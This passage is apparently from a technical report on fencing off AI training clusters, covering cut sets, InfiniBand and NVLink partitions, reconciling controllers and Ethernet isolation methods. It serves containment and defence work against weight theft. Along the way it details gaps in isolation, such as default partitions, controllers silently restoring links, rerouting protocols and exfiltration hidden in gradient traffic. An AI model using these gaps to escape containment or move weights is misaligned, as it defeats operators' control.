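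Having only two edge links makes the cluster easier to isolate, because two links are easier to find and close than thousands. Their limited capacity gives little protection until they are closed, since people are unlikely to notice a suspicious transfer, agree on a response and act within 80 seconds. The user storage links need even more attention, because in NVIDIA's reference design they have 16 times the capacity of the minimum edge connection. If those file servers also connect to systems outside the cluster, data could leave faster through them than through the edge.

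Limiting the speed of outgoing traffic, which Guo and Tomlinson mention for high-security data centers, would give operators more time. At 100 megabits a second, the same checkpoint would take more than 44 hours to leave. A limit this low should do little harm to a job whose training data and checkpoints are already inside the boundary, but it would be impractical for a cluster that saves checkpoints elsewhere. The limit also works only if it covers every link in the cut set, because a single forgotten management port at full speed would carry data ten times as fast as the limited exit.

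### Clusters that span buildings

The largest training clusters no longer have their backend network in one place, mostly because one site can't supply enough power. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) gives figures for Meta's multi-building RoCE fabric. Compared with communication inside a rack, delay is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone, 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. Capacity between buildings is the same as between zones in one building. Being split between halls makes some difference to the training job, but the network is designed to span them.

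Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, is a larger case. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* uses satellite images, infrared video and public filings to estimate that ten buildings with 471 megawatts of computing equipment were operating at the end of August 2026. Epoch AI expects 27 buildings and about 1,022 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. The site combines weatherproof tents, ordinary Meta data centers and colocation buildings, where Meta uses space that another company owns.

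In February 2026, Meta described the network that connects these buildings. Its top layer, called backend aggregation (BAG), is a set of very large Ethernet switches above each building's spine switches. In Meta's example, five buildings each connect to the BAG layer through a group of switches called a backend edge pod. In an alternative design, a building's top spine switches connect to the BAG layer directly.

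The links from the buildings to the BAG layer are typically oversubscribed by about 4.5 to 1, meaning the networks below could send 4.5 times as much traffic as those links can carry. The links between the BAG layers of each pair of regions can carry 16 to 48 petabits a second. Even at the lower figure, 2 terabytes would cross in a millisecond. The BAG layer also connects the regional networks to Meta's backbone, which joins the company's data centers over long distances.

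This last connection gives the Prometheus backend its own route off the site. In the clusters described earlier, the backend ends inside the facility, and data has to pass through a server or storage system to reach another network. At Prometheus, an operator who closed the frontend, storage and management links in every building would still have to block the BAG layer's links to the backbone and to other regions.

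The BAG layer has some advantages as a place to cut connections. All backend traffic between buildings has to pass through it, and one company operates it. Meta's engineers can already drain a group of BAG switches, moving traffic away before the group causes losses. In principle, they could also block links there without visiting each rack.

Meta's BAG switches use 800-gigabit ports, so 16 to 48 petabits a second corresponds to 20,000 to 60,000 links between two regions, or half as many if Meta's figure counts both directions. Operators would more likely change the routing or shut down whole switches than close ports one at a time. The network normally responds to failures by moving traffic to the remaining links, so if operators missed one group of switches, the traffic would slow down but still get through. Meta uses two wiring patterns between regions. One connects each switch to a single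 counterpart, which makes the links easier to list. The other spreads each switch's links over several counterparts, which makes the network more resilient and an incomplete cut more likely.

Meta encrypts the links between BAG layers with MACsec, a standard for protecting Ethernet traffic on a link. This stops someone who taps the fiber from reading the data, but the switches at both ends can still exchange traffic, so encrypting the links does not replace cutting them.

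Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta, which opened in October 2025, works with an earlier one in Wisconsin over what the company calls an AI wide area network, or AI WAN. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that this network has 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some new and some acquired years earlier. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* adds that Microsoft built the network for AI workloads and doesn't share it with general cloud traffic.

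A dedicated network is easier to close without disturbing other customers. However, closing the AI WAN wouldn't isolate the Atlanta site, because Microsoft also connects the site to its older AI supercomputers and to the rest of its Azure cloud. Each Fairwater data center runs as a single cluster, but a training job may span several of them, so fencing off one building may not be enough. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job."

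Companies can also buy this capability. NVIDIA announced Spectrum-XGS, an Ethernet technology for joining distant data centers, in August 2025, and insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025) named the cloud company CoreWeave among its first users. Spectrum-XGS is meant for connections longer than 500 meters, whether between buildings on one campus or sites in different countries. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* explains that the technology uses the same switches and network cards as the backend inside a data center, with control software that accounts for distance. In NVIDIA's tests between sites 10 kilometers apart, all-reduce operations achieved up to 1.9 times the bandwidth they did on ordinary Ethernet equipment.

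The shared hardware lets customers move network capacity between local and long-distance use as their needs change, so the model of a switch no longer indicates whether its ports lead to the next rack or to another city. An old list of connections out of the cluster could be wrong even if nobody has bought new equipment.

Training can be efficient over long distances. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia. A message took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, but training ran at more than 96 percent of its speed in one data center. The GPUs combined their gradients within each site, exchanged the results between sites, then distributed the totals locally. The software also overlapped the long-distance exchange with other work so that the GPUs spent little time waiting.

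This method reduces the traffic between sites, but the remaining traffic is still large compared with the model. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients of a 340-billion-parameter model take up 680 gigabytes, and so do its weights. When two sites perform an all-reduce, each has to send the other 680 gigabytes for every update. A program could therefore send out a full copy of the model using only as much data as a site normally sends in one update. A speed limit strict enough to delay such a theft would also stop the training, and a monitor that measured only volume would have trouble detecting the extra traffic.

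The hardware usually has a recognizable boundary between sites. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues, 2026) models this boundary as a set of exit switches, each with two 400-gigabit links to the other data center. The paper proposes placing extra machines next to these switches to hold packets that would otherwise be lost when traffic from the other site collides with a local burst. The machines could be ordinary servers or network cards with their own processors. If operators adopt the idea, the boundary will gain a new kind of device that stores training traffic, and the graph will have to include it.

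Isolating one site also fails to contain the model. Meta places parallel copies of a model at different locations, and Scazzariello and colleagues describe this as common in production. Closing the exit switches would then leave a complete set of weights on each side. Operators who wanted to isolate one damaged or compromised building might accept that, and they could conveniently cut the backend at an edge pod or a set of exit switches.

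To isolate the training job, *C* has to include every server that takes part in the gradient exchange, not just one cluster in one building. The links between those servers lie inside the boundary and can stay open, including links that run across a BAG layer or through long-distance fiber. The cut set contains the frontend, storage and management links at every site, and any backend links to equipment outside the job. At Prometheus, some of the links in the cut set are in buildings that Meta does not own.

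## How can part of an InfiniBand or NVLink network be fenced off?

If two clusters share InfiniBand switches, operators need to block traffic between the clusters without interrupting traffic within either. The same problem arises on an InfiniBand storage fabric that serves several clusters, and in a rack whose GPUs belong to different tenants. InfiniBand networks handle it with partitions, in which every packet carries a partition number and the hardware discards packets whose number doesn't match. NVLink uses a version of the same mechanism.

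### How a partition works

Most administrators of NVIDIA's InfiniBand networks work through the Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), a management product that includes the subnet manager. NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand* describes how a partition takes effect:

1. The administrator chooses which ports belong to the partition. UFM identifies each port by its GUID, a 64-bit number that the device keeps in its own memory.
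2. The subnet manager writes a table of partition keys (P_Keys) into each network card. If the administrator has turned on enforcement at the switches, it also writes the keys into the switch port next to the card.
3. When a program opens a connection, it picks a position in its card's table. It cannot supply a key of its own.
4. The card puts the key into every packet. The switch port or the receiving card compares the key with its own table and discards the packet if nothing matches.

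Without enforcement at the switches, an unwanted packet still crosses the network and uses bandwidth before the receiving card discards it.

A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 identify the partition, and the top bit is 1 for a full member or 0 for a limited member. Two ports can exchange packets only if the lower 15 bits of their P_Keys match and at least one port is a full member.

RDMAmojo's *Partition Key (P_Key)* (2014) illustrates the rule with four connections, and a similar example fits a shared cluster. Suppose port A, on a storage server, holds the key 0x8101. Ports B and C, on GPU servers of two different tenants, both hold 0x0101. Port D, on an unrelated server, holds 0x8102. The keys 0x8101 and 0x0101 differ only in the top bit, so A, B and C are all in partition 0x101.

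| Ports | Same partition? | At least one full member? | Can they exchange packets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B and C | Yes | No | No |
| A and D | No | Yes | No |
| B and D | No | Yes | No |
| C and D | No | Yes | No |

If the administrator removes B's key, B loses access to the storage server and C keeps it. Removing A's key cuts off both tenants, and no two ports can then communicate because B and C are only limited members. Removing D's key doesn't change which of these four ports can communicate.

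GPU servers that train a model together must be full members of their partition, because limited members cannot exchange gradients with one another. Limited membership suits tenants who share a service but should not reach each other directly. If that service is storage, though, the tenants could still pass files to each other through it.

A port can also hold several keys. If A held 0x8102 as well as 0x8101, it could serve D too and would connect the two partitions in the same way.

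Even experienced programmers can mistake the limited and full keys of one partition for keys of two different partitions. Bugge's *IB/cma* proposed a correction to the Linux kernel, which printed mismatch warnings for one such pair, 0x2a00 and 0xaa00. A script that checks a partition by comparing all 16 bits would make the same mistake.

### What happens to connections already open

Removing a partition key does not close the connections that use it. Each connection refers to a position in its card's key table, and the card notifies the software when the table changes. According to RDMAmojo, a receiving card silently drops packets whose key doesn't match and leaves the connection's state unchanged. Some cards also count the dropped packets.

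On a reliable connection, the sender retries if no acknowledgment arrives. If the retries run out, the program receives an error listed in NVIDIA's *Events*. Data stops flowing as soon as the hardware has the new tables, but the program may not find out until it receives that error. If the administrator restores the key before then, the connection should be able to continue.

Editing the configuration can also break connections that the operator wanted to keep, because the subnet manager may rearrange the key table in the process. Etigin's *IPoIB* fixed this problem in the Linux software that carries ordinary IP traffic over InfiniBand. The software had looked up its key's position only once, so it could use the wrong entry after a rearrangement. Other programs also need to check whether their key has moved.

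The safest way to fence off a running cluster is to leave its partition key unchanged and remove outside ports from its partition. The GPUs can then keep exchanging gradients over their existing connections. Moving the GPUs to a new partition would also isolate them, but it would break the connections the job is using. Removing outside ports works only if the cluster already had its own partition when the job began, and many clusters may not have one.

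### The default partition

Every InfiniBand network has a default partition, which lets the subnet manager and other management services reach the servers. According to NVIDIA's *Partitioning*, a chapter of the UFM manual, UFM makes every server port a full member of this partition unless an administrator changes the setting. With full membership, two servers can communicate through the default partition even if their other partitions differ, so removing their other partition keys does not isolate them from each other.

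NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends making the servers limited members of the default partition instead, so that they can use it to reach the management machines but not each other. But UFM also makes routers and gateways full members, so a fenced-off cluster could still reach Ethernet through the default partition. The operator would also have to check the membership of any gateway.

Changing the default membership to limited in an emergency could interrupt jobs across the network, including the neighbors' jobs. Limited members can't communicate with each other, so GPUs on different servers would lose their connection in every job that uses the default partition's key. The new setting also takes effect only after UFM restarts. Operators therefore need to make this change before training starts.

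The partition file, which lists the members of each partition, is another weakness. If the subnet manager can't find or read this file, it makes every port a full member of the default partition. The network keeps running, but nothing separates the servers any more.

### Protecting the subnet manager

The subnet manager writes the P_Key tables using special management packets, which the hardware exempts from P_Key checks. Partitions alone therefore can't stop a compromised server from trying to change the configuration.

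The main defense is the management key, or M_Key. A port rejects changes from anyone who doesn't have its M_Key, and it can alert the subnet manager to the attempt. NVIDIA recommends giving each port a different random key and changing the keys every 24 hours. The network cards can also block management packets to and from the server's own software, which is useful when a tenant has full control of the server. A list of approved subnet managers keeps any other from taking over.

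M_Key protection can expire so that a new subnet manager can take control if the old one fails. If a port reports a wrong key and gets no response within a set time, it drops its protection. NVIDIA recommends a limit of 60 seconds. A cluster cut off from its subnet manager could lose its protection this way, so the operator should have an approved standby manager inside the boundary.

Partitions also depend on the ports' GUIDs, which the subnet manager learns by querying each device, and a compromised network card could report a false one. NVIDIA's remedy is a static topology file that lists which device should be connected to each switch port. The subnet manager compares the network it discovers with the file and doesn't configure devices that aren't listed. Someone has to update the file after every change to the network, which is a lot of work in a cluster where technicians often replace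 failed parts.

In 2026, NVIDIA introduced security profiles that apply many of these settings with one click. The General profile is a basic setup for single-tenant networks. Bare Metal Cloud turns on P_Key isolation between tenants. Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds random keys for every type of management packet, controls which GUIDs may join, and limits how many management packets a server can send. UFM can also produce a security report with a score and suggested fixes.

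The profiles should prevent many mistakes, since an administrator doesn't have to edit dozens of settings by hand. But a company that trains its own models on its own cluster is a single tenant and could reasonably choose the General profile. It might then lack both the partitions and the protections it needs when it wants to isolate part of the network. A good score on the security report also doesn't show that packets are blocked, because UFM produces the report by analyzing settings and logs.

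### Are partitions stronger than VLANs?

Ethernet's closest equivalent is the virtual LAN (VLAN), in which switches separate traffic by a number in each packet. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* argues that InfiniBand partitions are stronger because network cards and switch chips enforce them in hardware, whereas VLANs are "software constructs."

That contrast is overstated, since Ethernet switches also check VLAN numbers in their chips. InfiniBand's advantage is at the server, where the network card checks each packet, and even someone with full control of the operating system can't choose a different partition if the management keys are in place. With VLANs, software on the server can often write any VLAN number, so the separation depends on whether the switch port accepts it. RDMAmojo describes partitioning as only a little more powerful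 than VLANs, a more modest assessment than NVIDIA's.

NVIDIA's documents are also inconsistent about how strong the protection is. The article calls it nearly impossible to fake a GUID, but *Security in InfiniBand* treats faked GUIDs as a risk and offers the static topology file as a defense. NVIDIA's announcement of the security profiles describes tenants as "cryptographically" separated, while *Security in InfiniBand* states that the keys are not used for cryptography. They work more like passwords sent with the packets. A partition encrypts nothing, so someone who taps a cable could read the traffic unless software has encrypted it.

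NVIDIA's claim is therefore reasonable if an administrator has applied all the recommended settings. With UFM's default settings, every server can reach every other, so they are not separated as they would be on different VLANs. Central control also creates a single point of failure, since anyone who can log in to UFM as an administrator can rewrite every partition. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* tells operators to change the default administrator password, which is 123456.

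### Software that undoes manual changes

Cloud providers manage partitions with a controller, a program that records which servers belong to which tenant and configures the network to match. They rarely edit partitions by hand. If an operator does so in an emergency, the controller may treat the change as an error and reverse it.

One such program, NVIDIA Infra Controller, keeps a database of which partition each tenant's server should be in. By default, a component called IbFabricMonitor compares this record with the actual membership in UFM every 60 seconds. It adds missing ports back to their partitions and removes ports from partitions where they don't belong. After making a change, it checks again about a second later. NVIDIA says the monitor will reverse changes that someone makes directly in UFM.

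Suppose an operator removes a GPU server from partition 0x101 using UFM's own interface. UFM confirms the change, and the server loses contact with the other members. Within about a minute, the monitor detects that the server is missing and adds it back to the partition. The operator may have moved on to another task by then, believing the server is isolated.

Quarantining the server in a new partition could fail in a way that is harder to notice. The monitor removes unexpected members only from partitions in the number ranges it manages, which are 0x100 to 0x1ff and 0x300 to 0x3ff in NVIDIA's sample configuration. If the operator moved the server to a new partition numbered 0x400, the monitor would put it back in 0x101 without removing it from 0x400. The server would then be in both partitions, but someone who checked only the quarantine partition would see nothing wrong.

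The operator therefore has to change the controller's record as well as the network. In Infra Controller, the tenant normally makes this change by assigning its server to a different partition through a programming interface. If the operator suspects the tenant, or software running on the tenant's servers, the operator also has to revoke any credentials they could use to change the record back.

Infra Controller has an emergency command for removing a server from UFM's partitions. NVIDIA's description of the monitor mentions no exception for servers removed this way, so the monitor would presumably add the server back if the record still assigned it to those partitions. Operators should test this before they rely on the command.

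Another option is to turn off Infra Controller's management of InfiniBand, which stops the monitor. This requires changing a settings file and restarting the controller's main service. Existing partitions would stay as they are, but the controller could no longer add new tenants' servers to partitions or remove servers when tenants leave. Co-located workloads already running should be unaffected, although their operators couldn't make routine changes until someone turned InfiniBand management back on.

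The monitor's statistics could also mislead people during an emergency. They include the number of servers missing from their assigned partitions, which should normally be zero. But if an operator has isolated a server without updating the record, a zero means that the monitor has undone the isolation by putting the server back.

Other layers of software can cause the same problem. UFM generates the partition file, and administrators can't edit it directly. They have to put additions in a separate file, which UFM merges into the main one. Other companies also sell controllers, and Netris' *NVIDIA UFM (InfiniBand) Integration* describes a plugin that creates and maintains P_Keys through UFM. Before making an emergency change, an operator needs to know which program ultimately controls the partitions.

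### Switching off ports or links instead

Besides using partitions, an operator can separate parts of an InfiniBand network by turning off the switch ports that connect to the cluster's servers, or the links between groups of switches. No packet, not even a management packet, can cross a link that is off, whatever keys it carries.

| Method | Effect on traffic inside the cluster | Does it block management packets? | Main risk |
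|---|---|---|---|
| Remove outside ports from the cluster's partition | Continues | No | The ports share another partition, or a controller restores them |
| Turn off the servers' backend ports | Stops | Yes, on those ports | The training job fails |
| Turn off links between switches | Continues if it doesn't need those links | Yes, if no other path remains | The operator misses a link or disconnects a neighbor |

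Turning off the servers' own ports makes sense when the operator wants to stop the job or remove a few damaged servers. To keep the job running, the operator should instead cut the links between the cluster's switches and equipment outside the cluster. This is simple if the cluster has its own leaf and spine switches and only a few links lead out of it.

Isolating a cluster by turning off links is much harder when clusters share a spine, as the groups of servers in NVIDIA's SuperPOD for B300 servers do. Turning off every link from one group's leaf switches to the spine would separate that group from the rest of the network, but it would also cut the backend paths between GPUs in different positions within the group, because those paths run through the spine too. A partition is a better choice here because operators can define it by a list of servers, regardless of how those servers are cabled.

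Both methods affect open connections similarly. According to NVIDIA's *Events*, a link failure does not in itself change a connection's state, but the sender may run out of retries if the link stays down. How a training job responds to lost connections depends on its software.

The subnet manager regularly enforces the static topology file, which gives each link's intended state as active or disabled. An operator who turns off a link should also mark it as disabled in that file, in case the subnet manager tries to turn it back on. NVIDIA's sample file lists each link between two switches twice, once from each end, so the operator would have to change both lines.

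Turning off links could also leave the subnet manager outside the boundary. The cluster's switches would normally keep forwarding packets along their existing routes, but no manager could choose new routes after a cable or switch failed. This is another reason to keep a standby manager inside the boundary. For a cluster with few outside links, the most robust approach would be to turn off those links and also set partition keys. A mistake in the keys then wouldn't reconnect the cluster, and the partition would still block ordinary traffic if a cable were overlooked.

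### Partitions inside an NVLink rack

NVLink connects GPUs only within an NVLink domain, which for NVIDIA's GB200 systems is either a rack of 72 GPUs or two racks of 36 GPUs joined by cables. An operator who isolates whole domains therefore doesn't have to change anything on NVLink. Partitions are needed only when the boundary splits a domain, for example because two tenants share a rack.

The NVLink control software assigns a P_Key to each GPU and sets up routes so that GPUs can access one another's memory only within their partition (NVIDIA, 2025). The software includes a subnet manager adapted from InfiniBand's. By default, all the GPUs in a domain share one partition. An administrator can divide them into up to 72 partitions, and creating one takes a few seconds. Unlike an InfiniBand port, a GPU can belong to only one NVLink partition at a time.

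The two GPUs connected to each NVIDIA Grace processor could share data even if they were in different partitions. A feature called Extended GPU Memory lets both of them use part of the processor's memory, and this access doesn't go through NVLink. NVIDIA recommends turning the feature off unless each partition consists of whole trays. An operator who follows this advice and keeps the feature on can divide a 72-GPU rack into at most 18 partitions, one for each tray.

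Moving a GPU between partitions also disrupts its work. NVIDIA recommends resetting a GPU after adding it to a partition to clear its memory and any old routes. After an administrator removes a GPU, the status shown on the server can be out of date and still indicate a successful connection, so administrators should check the partition with the control software's own tools.

Turning off an NVLink switch is not a practical way to isolate one tenant, because partitions keep tenants' data apart but share the same switches. In a single-rack domain, if one switch fails, every GPU in every partition loses its NVLink connection.

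Partitions can also be lost when the control software restarts. The software normally restores them from information stored on the switch tray where it was running, but it can't use that information if it starts on a different tray. An administrator can also configure it to erase its saved settings when it restarts. If the default partition is enabled too, all the GPUs then end up in one partition again.

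Infra Controller manages NVLink partitions with a separate monitor, which may take longer to reverse a manual change. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, the monitor runs every 60 seconds by default but skips racks whose records haven't changed. It fully checks each rack only every 10 minutes, which is when it detects changes made directly in the NVLink control software. An operator could isolate a GPU and confirm after five minutes that the change had held, but the monitor could still reverse it a few minutes later.

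An NVLink partition also doesn't affect the other networks. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* describes Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink as three independent networks, each with its own controls and checks. A tray that loses its NVLink connection to the rest of the rack can still use its network cards to reach the same GPUs over the backend fabric, if the partitions there allow it. To isolate part of a rack, the operator has to change the partitions on both NVLink and InfiniBand and separately block the servers' Ethernet connections.

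## How can Ethernet switches, network cards and firewalls fence off a cluster?

Even a cluster with an InfiniBand backend uses Ethernet for its frontend and management networks, and often for storage. Operators can block this traffic at the switches in four ways. The most selective is an access-control list, which drops only packets that match certain rules. Operators can also remove ports from a shared virtual network, withdraw the routes that lead to the cluster, or shut down ports to stop all traffic on a link. Firewalls and some network cards can block traffic too. The cards are especially useful when operators don't trust the software on the servers.

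### Access-control lists

An access-control list (ACL) is a set of rules that permit or deny packets according to their headers. According to Cisco's *Access Control List*, the rules on switches that run SONiC can match IP addresses, protocols and port numbers, and each list applies to packets entering or leaving a particular interface. Operators could therefore let a cluster's monitoring data out while blocking everything else on the same link.

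To isolate a cluster, the list should permit traffic between the cluster's own servers, permit a few necessary exceptions and deny everything else. Everyday lists often block specific traffic and permit the rest, which leaves open any path that nobody thought to block. For instance, an example list in Juniper's *Policy Assurance Operations* blocks some remote-login traffic between two groups of servers, then permits all other IP traffic from the first group's network.

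The list also has to cover both versions of the Internet Protocol, because IPv4 rules don't match IPv6 packets. In *Type 5 EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Implementation*, Juniper ran all its tests of a multi-tenant GPU backend over IPv6, so IPv4 rules would have stopped none of that traffic. The servers in those tests generated their own addresses, apparently using an identifier from the network card. Replacing the card could therefore break a rule that matches a single address, so matching the link's whole address range is safer.

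A switch normally checks each packet separately and doesn't remember connections, so a new blocking rule cuts off existing connections at once. NVIDIA's *Create an ACL to Block New TCP Sessions Using TCP Flags* explains how to spare them by blocking only the packets that open a TCP connection. Administrators can use this method to take a server out of service gently, but it would also let a file transfer already in progress finish.

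Replacing an ACL can also let traffic flow freely for a time, because some switches change the list line by line and the rules could be incomplete during the change. Juniper's Apstra management software avoids this by applying a temporary list to the port, rewriting the original list and then switching the port back. The switch must hold both lists during the change in TCAM, the small, fast memory that stores ACL rules, so Juniper recommends filling no more than half of it.

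NVIDIA's switch software, Cumulus Linux, reserves half the TCAM for updates by default. Administrators can turn off the reservation to fit more rules, but according to NVIDIA's *Netfilter*, an update then interrupts traffic if there isn't enough free space. An emergency change on a switch with a nearly full TCAM could therefore interrupt traffic for systems outside the cluster.

### Removing ports from a virtual network

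Many shared Ethernet networks give each tenant a virtual network. Each leaf switch keeps a separate routing table, called a VRF (virtual routing and forwarding), for every tenant and assigns each server's port to one of these tables. The leaf switches use the EVPN protocol to exchange lists of the addresses they can reach for each tenant. They use VXLAN to wrap a tenant's packet in a second set of headers before sending it across the shared network. The VXLAN network identifier (VNI) in these headers is a number that indicates which tenant the packet belongs to.

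Juniper's *Appendix B* gives an example in which a GPU on Server 1 sends data to a GPU on Server 3, at the address 10.1.1.32. Server 1 is plugged into one leaf switch (here called Leaf A) and Server 3 into another (Leaf B). The packet travels as follows:

1. Server 1's network card puts the RDMA message in a UDP/IP packet addressed to 10.1.1.32 and sends it to Leaf A.
2. Leaf A looks up the address in the VRF to which Server 1's port belongs. It finds a route that Leaf B announced, with Leaf B's own address, 10.0.1.9, and the VNI 1.
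3. Leaf A adds a VXLAN header containing the VNI, and an outer IP header addressed to Leaf B.
4. A spine switch reads only the outer header and forwards the packet to Leaf B.
5. Leaf B removes the outer headers, uses the VNI to choose the right VRF, finds Server 3's port and delivers the packet.

Suppose operators want to isolate a cluster that includes Server 1, and Server 3 is outside the cluster but shares the cluster's VRF. The operators remove Server 3's port from the VRF on Leaf B, which then withdraws its route to 10.1.1.32. Leaf A no longer has a route to that address, so it drops Server 1's next packet to Server 3. If an earlier packet is still crossing the spine, Leaf B drops it because the VRF no longer contains Server 3's port. Server 1 receives no acknowledgment and eventually stops retrying.

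This can fail if the VRF has a default route, which handles every address that has no more specific entry. Leaf A would then send the packet along the default route, perhaps to a router outside the cluster.

On many switches, removing server 3's port from its VRF without reassigning it puts it in the global routing table, which the switches use to reach one another. In Juniper's IPv4 design, each leaf switch announces its directly connected addresses from that table to the rest of the network. The server might therefore be able to reach the switches themselves. Operators can avoid this by moving the port to an empty VRF or shutting it down.

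If the cluster already has its own VRF, the operators may not have to move any server ports. Such a VRF usually has a few deliberate connections to other networks. Netris's *Multi-Tenancy In AI Clouds* (2026), a white paper on the company's network-automation product, describes a common design in which storage has its own virtual network, which exchanges selected routes with each tenant's network. NVIDIA's server-management software can reach the tenants' servers in the same way. Other connections lead to outside routers and firewalls.

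Deleting the cluster's route exchanges and outside connections would isolate it, but its GPUs would keep the routes they use to reach each other. Other tenants would keep their own route exchanges with the storage network. This is the Ethernet equivalent of removing outside ports from an InfiniBand partition, and it also works only if the operators have already separated the cluster.

The amount of work depends on how operators set up the virtual network. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* compares a routed design, which uses one VNI per tenant, with a VLAN-based design, which uses eight. The VLAN-based design gives finer control over individual links, but removing only seven of the eight VNIs could leave the tenant connected through the last.

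### Withdrawing routes

Operators can also leave the ports in their VRFs and change what the switches announce. According to Juniper's *Type 5 EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric Implementation*, each announcement contains a range of server addresses, the tenant's VNI, the address of the leaf switch to send packets to, and a label called a route target. Other leaf switches use the route target to select the VRF for the route. If a leaf switch withdraws its announcement, the others delete the route and can no longer send packets to those servers.

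Withdrawing the cluster's routes blocks only incoming traffic. The cluster's leaf switches still have routes to outside networks, so the cluster can keep sending packets out. A TCP connection would fail because replies couldn't return, but a program could still send data over UDP, which doesn't require replies. To block outgoing traffic as well, the operators have to stop the cluster's switches from accepting outside routes.

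One way to do both is to give the cluster's VRF a new route target that no other VRF uses. The operators could add the new target on all the cluster's switches before removing the old one from any of them. If they replaced the target on one switch at a time, the changed switches would stop importing routes from the rest, which would split the training job in two.

Changing routes doesn't separate two servers on the same leaf switch. The switch can forward traffic between its own ports without a route announcement, and Juniper notes that this traffic stays on the switch and never enters VXLAN. If a co-located workload shares both a leaf switch and a VRF with the cluster, the operators need an ACL, a VRF change or a port shutdown at that switch to separate them.

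The operators also have to change the right routes. The network beneath the virtual ones has its own routes, which tell the switches how to reach one another. Withdrawing Leaf A's own address from these would cut off every tenant on Leaf A from the other switches. It is also hard for an ACL on a spine switch to pick out one server's packets, because their outer headers contain only the leaf switches' addresses.

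### Shutting ports

Shutting down a switch port stops all traffic on the link, including IPv6 packets and protocols that nobody wrote a filtering rule for. The devices at both ends detect that the link is down. A shut port allows no exceptions, so operators who still want a server's monitoring data need to leave another link open.

Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* describes leaf switches whose 800-gigabit ports can each split into two 400-gigabit links. Software can turn off just one of these links, but a technician who pulled out the optical module could also disconnect a neighbor's server.

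The table compares the four methods for a cluster whose internal traffic should continue.

| Method | Smallest target | Effect on open connections | Risk if only half applied | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access-control list | One address, protocol or port number | Breaks them, unless the rules spare them | Traffic leaves through switches that lack the list | Restore the old list |
| Removal from a VRF | One switch port, or one exchange of routes | Breaks them | Ports still in the VRF can reach the cluster | Put the port or exchange back |
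| Route withdrawal | One range of addresses | Breaks those that need replies | One-way traffic leaves, or the job splits | Announce the routes again |
| Port shutdown | One link | Breaks them | Traffic moves to links that are still on | Turn the port back on |

Each of these changes should take effect within seconds on a single switch, although a route change also has to spread through the network. Finding the right ports and sending commands to dozens of switches would probably take longer. Netris warns that changes to Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink take effect at different speeds, which leaves short periods when isolation is incomplete. Its software reports changes that reached only part of the system. As with InfiniBand partitions, controllers of this kind may reverse manual changes.

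Shutting ports is the safest choice for links that don't need to carry traffic. Operators can keep ACLs for the few links that need exceptions and delete the cluster's route exchanges as a second barrier. They should save the changes, because many switches return to their last saved configuration when they restart.

### Why RoCE needs extra care

RoCE version 2 packets, which normally use UDP port 4791, can go anywhere the switches have a route. A RoCE backend therefore stays separate only while no cable or route joins it to another network. One new cable and a few lines of configuration might be enough to connect it to the frontend.

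Newer versions of RDMA are better at routing traffic around failures. In 2026, Meta introduced MetaRoCE, a protocol for clusters that may span several data centers and regions. It spreads each connection over many paths, and the network card moves traffic away from any path that fails. In Meta's tests, traffic recovered from the simulated failure of whole planes of switches without help from an operator. This makes training more reliable, but it would also help traffic get around a partition that left some paths open, because the card responds to a blocked path as it would to a broken one. Meta also offers a software version that runs on ordinary Linux machines, so a computer receiving the data outside the cluster wouldn't need a special network card.

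Google Cloud's RDMA networks lack the features that would connect them to other networks. According to Google Cloud's *RDMA network profiles*, they accept only RDMA cards, stay within one zone and support no external IP addresses, virtual private networks (VPNs), static routes or links to other virtual networks. However, each machine's primary network card must be on a regular network, so data can still leave through the machine. If a cluster has an RDMA network to itself, operators could isolate the cluster by blocking the regular network and leaving the RDMA network unchanged.

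If the cluster shares its RDMA network with other machines, the operators have fewer options. The network permits all traffic by default, and the firewall Google Cloud offers for it filters only incoming packets and can't distinguish between protocols. To stop the cluster from sending data to another machine, the operators therefore have to block the packets on the receiving side.

For its firewall, Google Cloud recommends denying all incoming traffic and then adding higher-priority rules that allow traffic between machines with certain tags. On a running cluster, adding the allow rules first would be better, because the deny rule alone would stop the gradient exchange. Bare-metal servers, which customers rent without Google's virtual machine software, don't support this firewall.

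A firewall in the server's operating system is not enough, because RDMA data bypasses it. It might block the ordinary TCP messages that some programs use to set up an RDMA connection, but not the data that follows.

Blocking only RDMA would be a mistake too. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training at Scale* (Huang, Cui et al., 2026) describes communication software that switches to TCP if RDMA fails, which ByteDance uses for its recommendation, search and advertising models. With software like this, an ACL that blocked only UDP port 4791 would slow the traffic but not stop it.

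### What firewalls can and can't do

Firewalls in a GPU data center normally sit at the edge of the frontend network, where traffic enters and leaves. Unlike a simple ACL, a firewall can track connections, and many can inspect packet contents. A firewall can isolate a cluster only from destinations on the firewall's far side, so the cluster can still reach storage systems and neighboring servers on the near side.

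GPUs exchange too much traffic for firewalls between them to be practical. The eight servers in Juniper's lab design have 64 GPUs and 25.6 terabits a second of backend capacity. NVIDIA rates its newest security processor, BlueField-4, at up to 800 gigabits a second, so inspecting all of that traffic would take at least 32 processors. NVIDIA's SuperPOD with 576 servers would need 4,608, or one for every GPU.

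Much of the backend traffic stays on a single leaf switch and would never reach a central firewall. Any delay from inspection would slow the whole job, because each collective operation waits for the slowest transfer. Inspection probably wouldn't reveal much either, since gradients and stolen weights both look like long arrays of numbers. Isolation only requires filtering backend packets by address, which switches can do at full speed.

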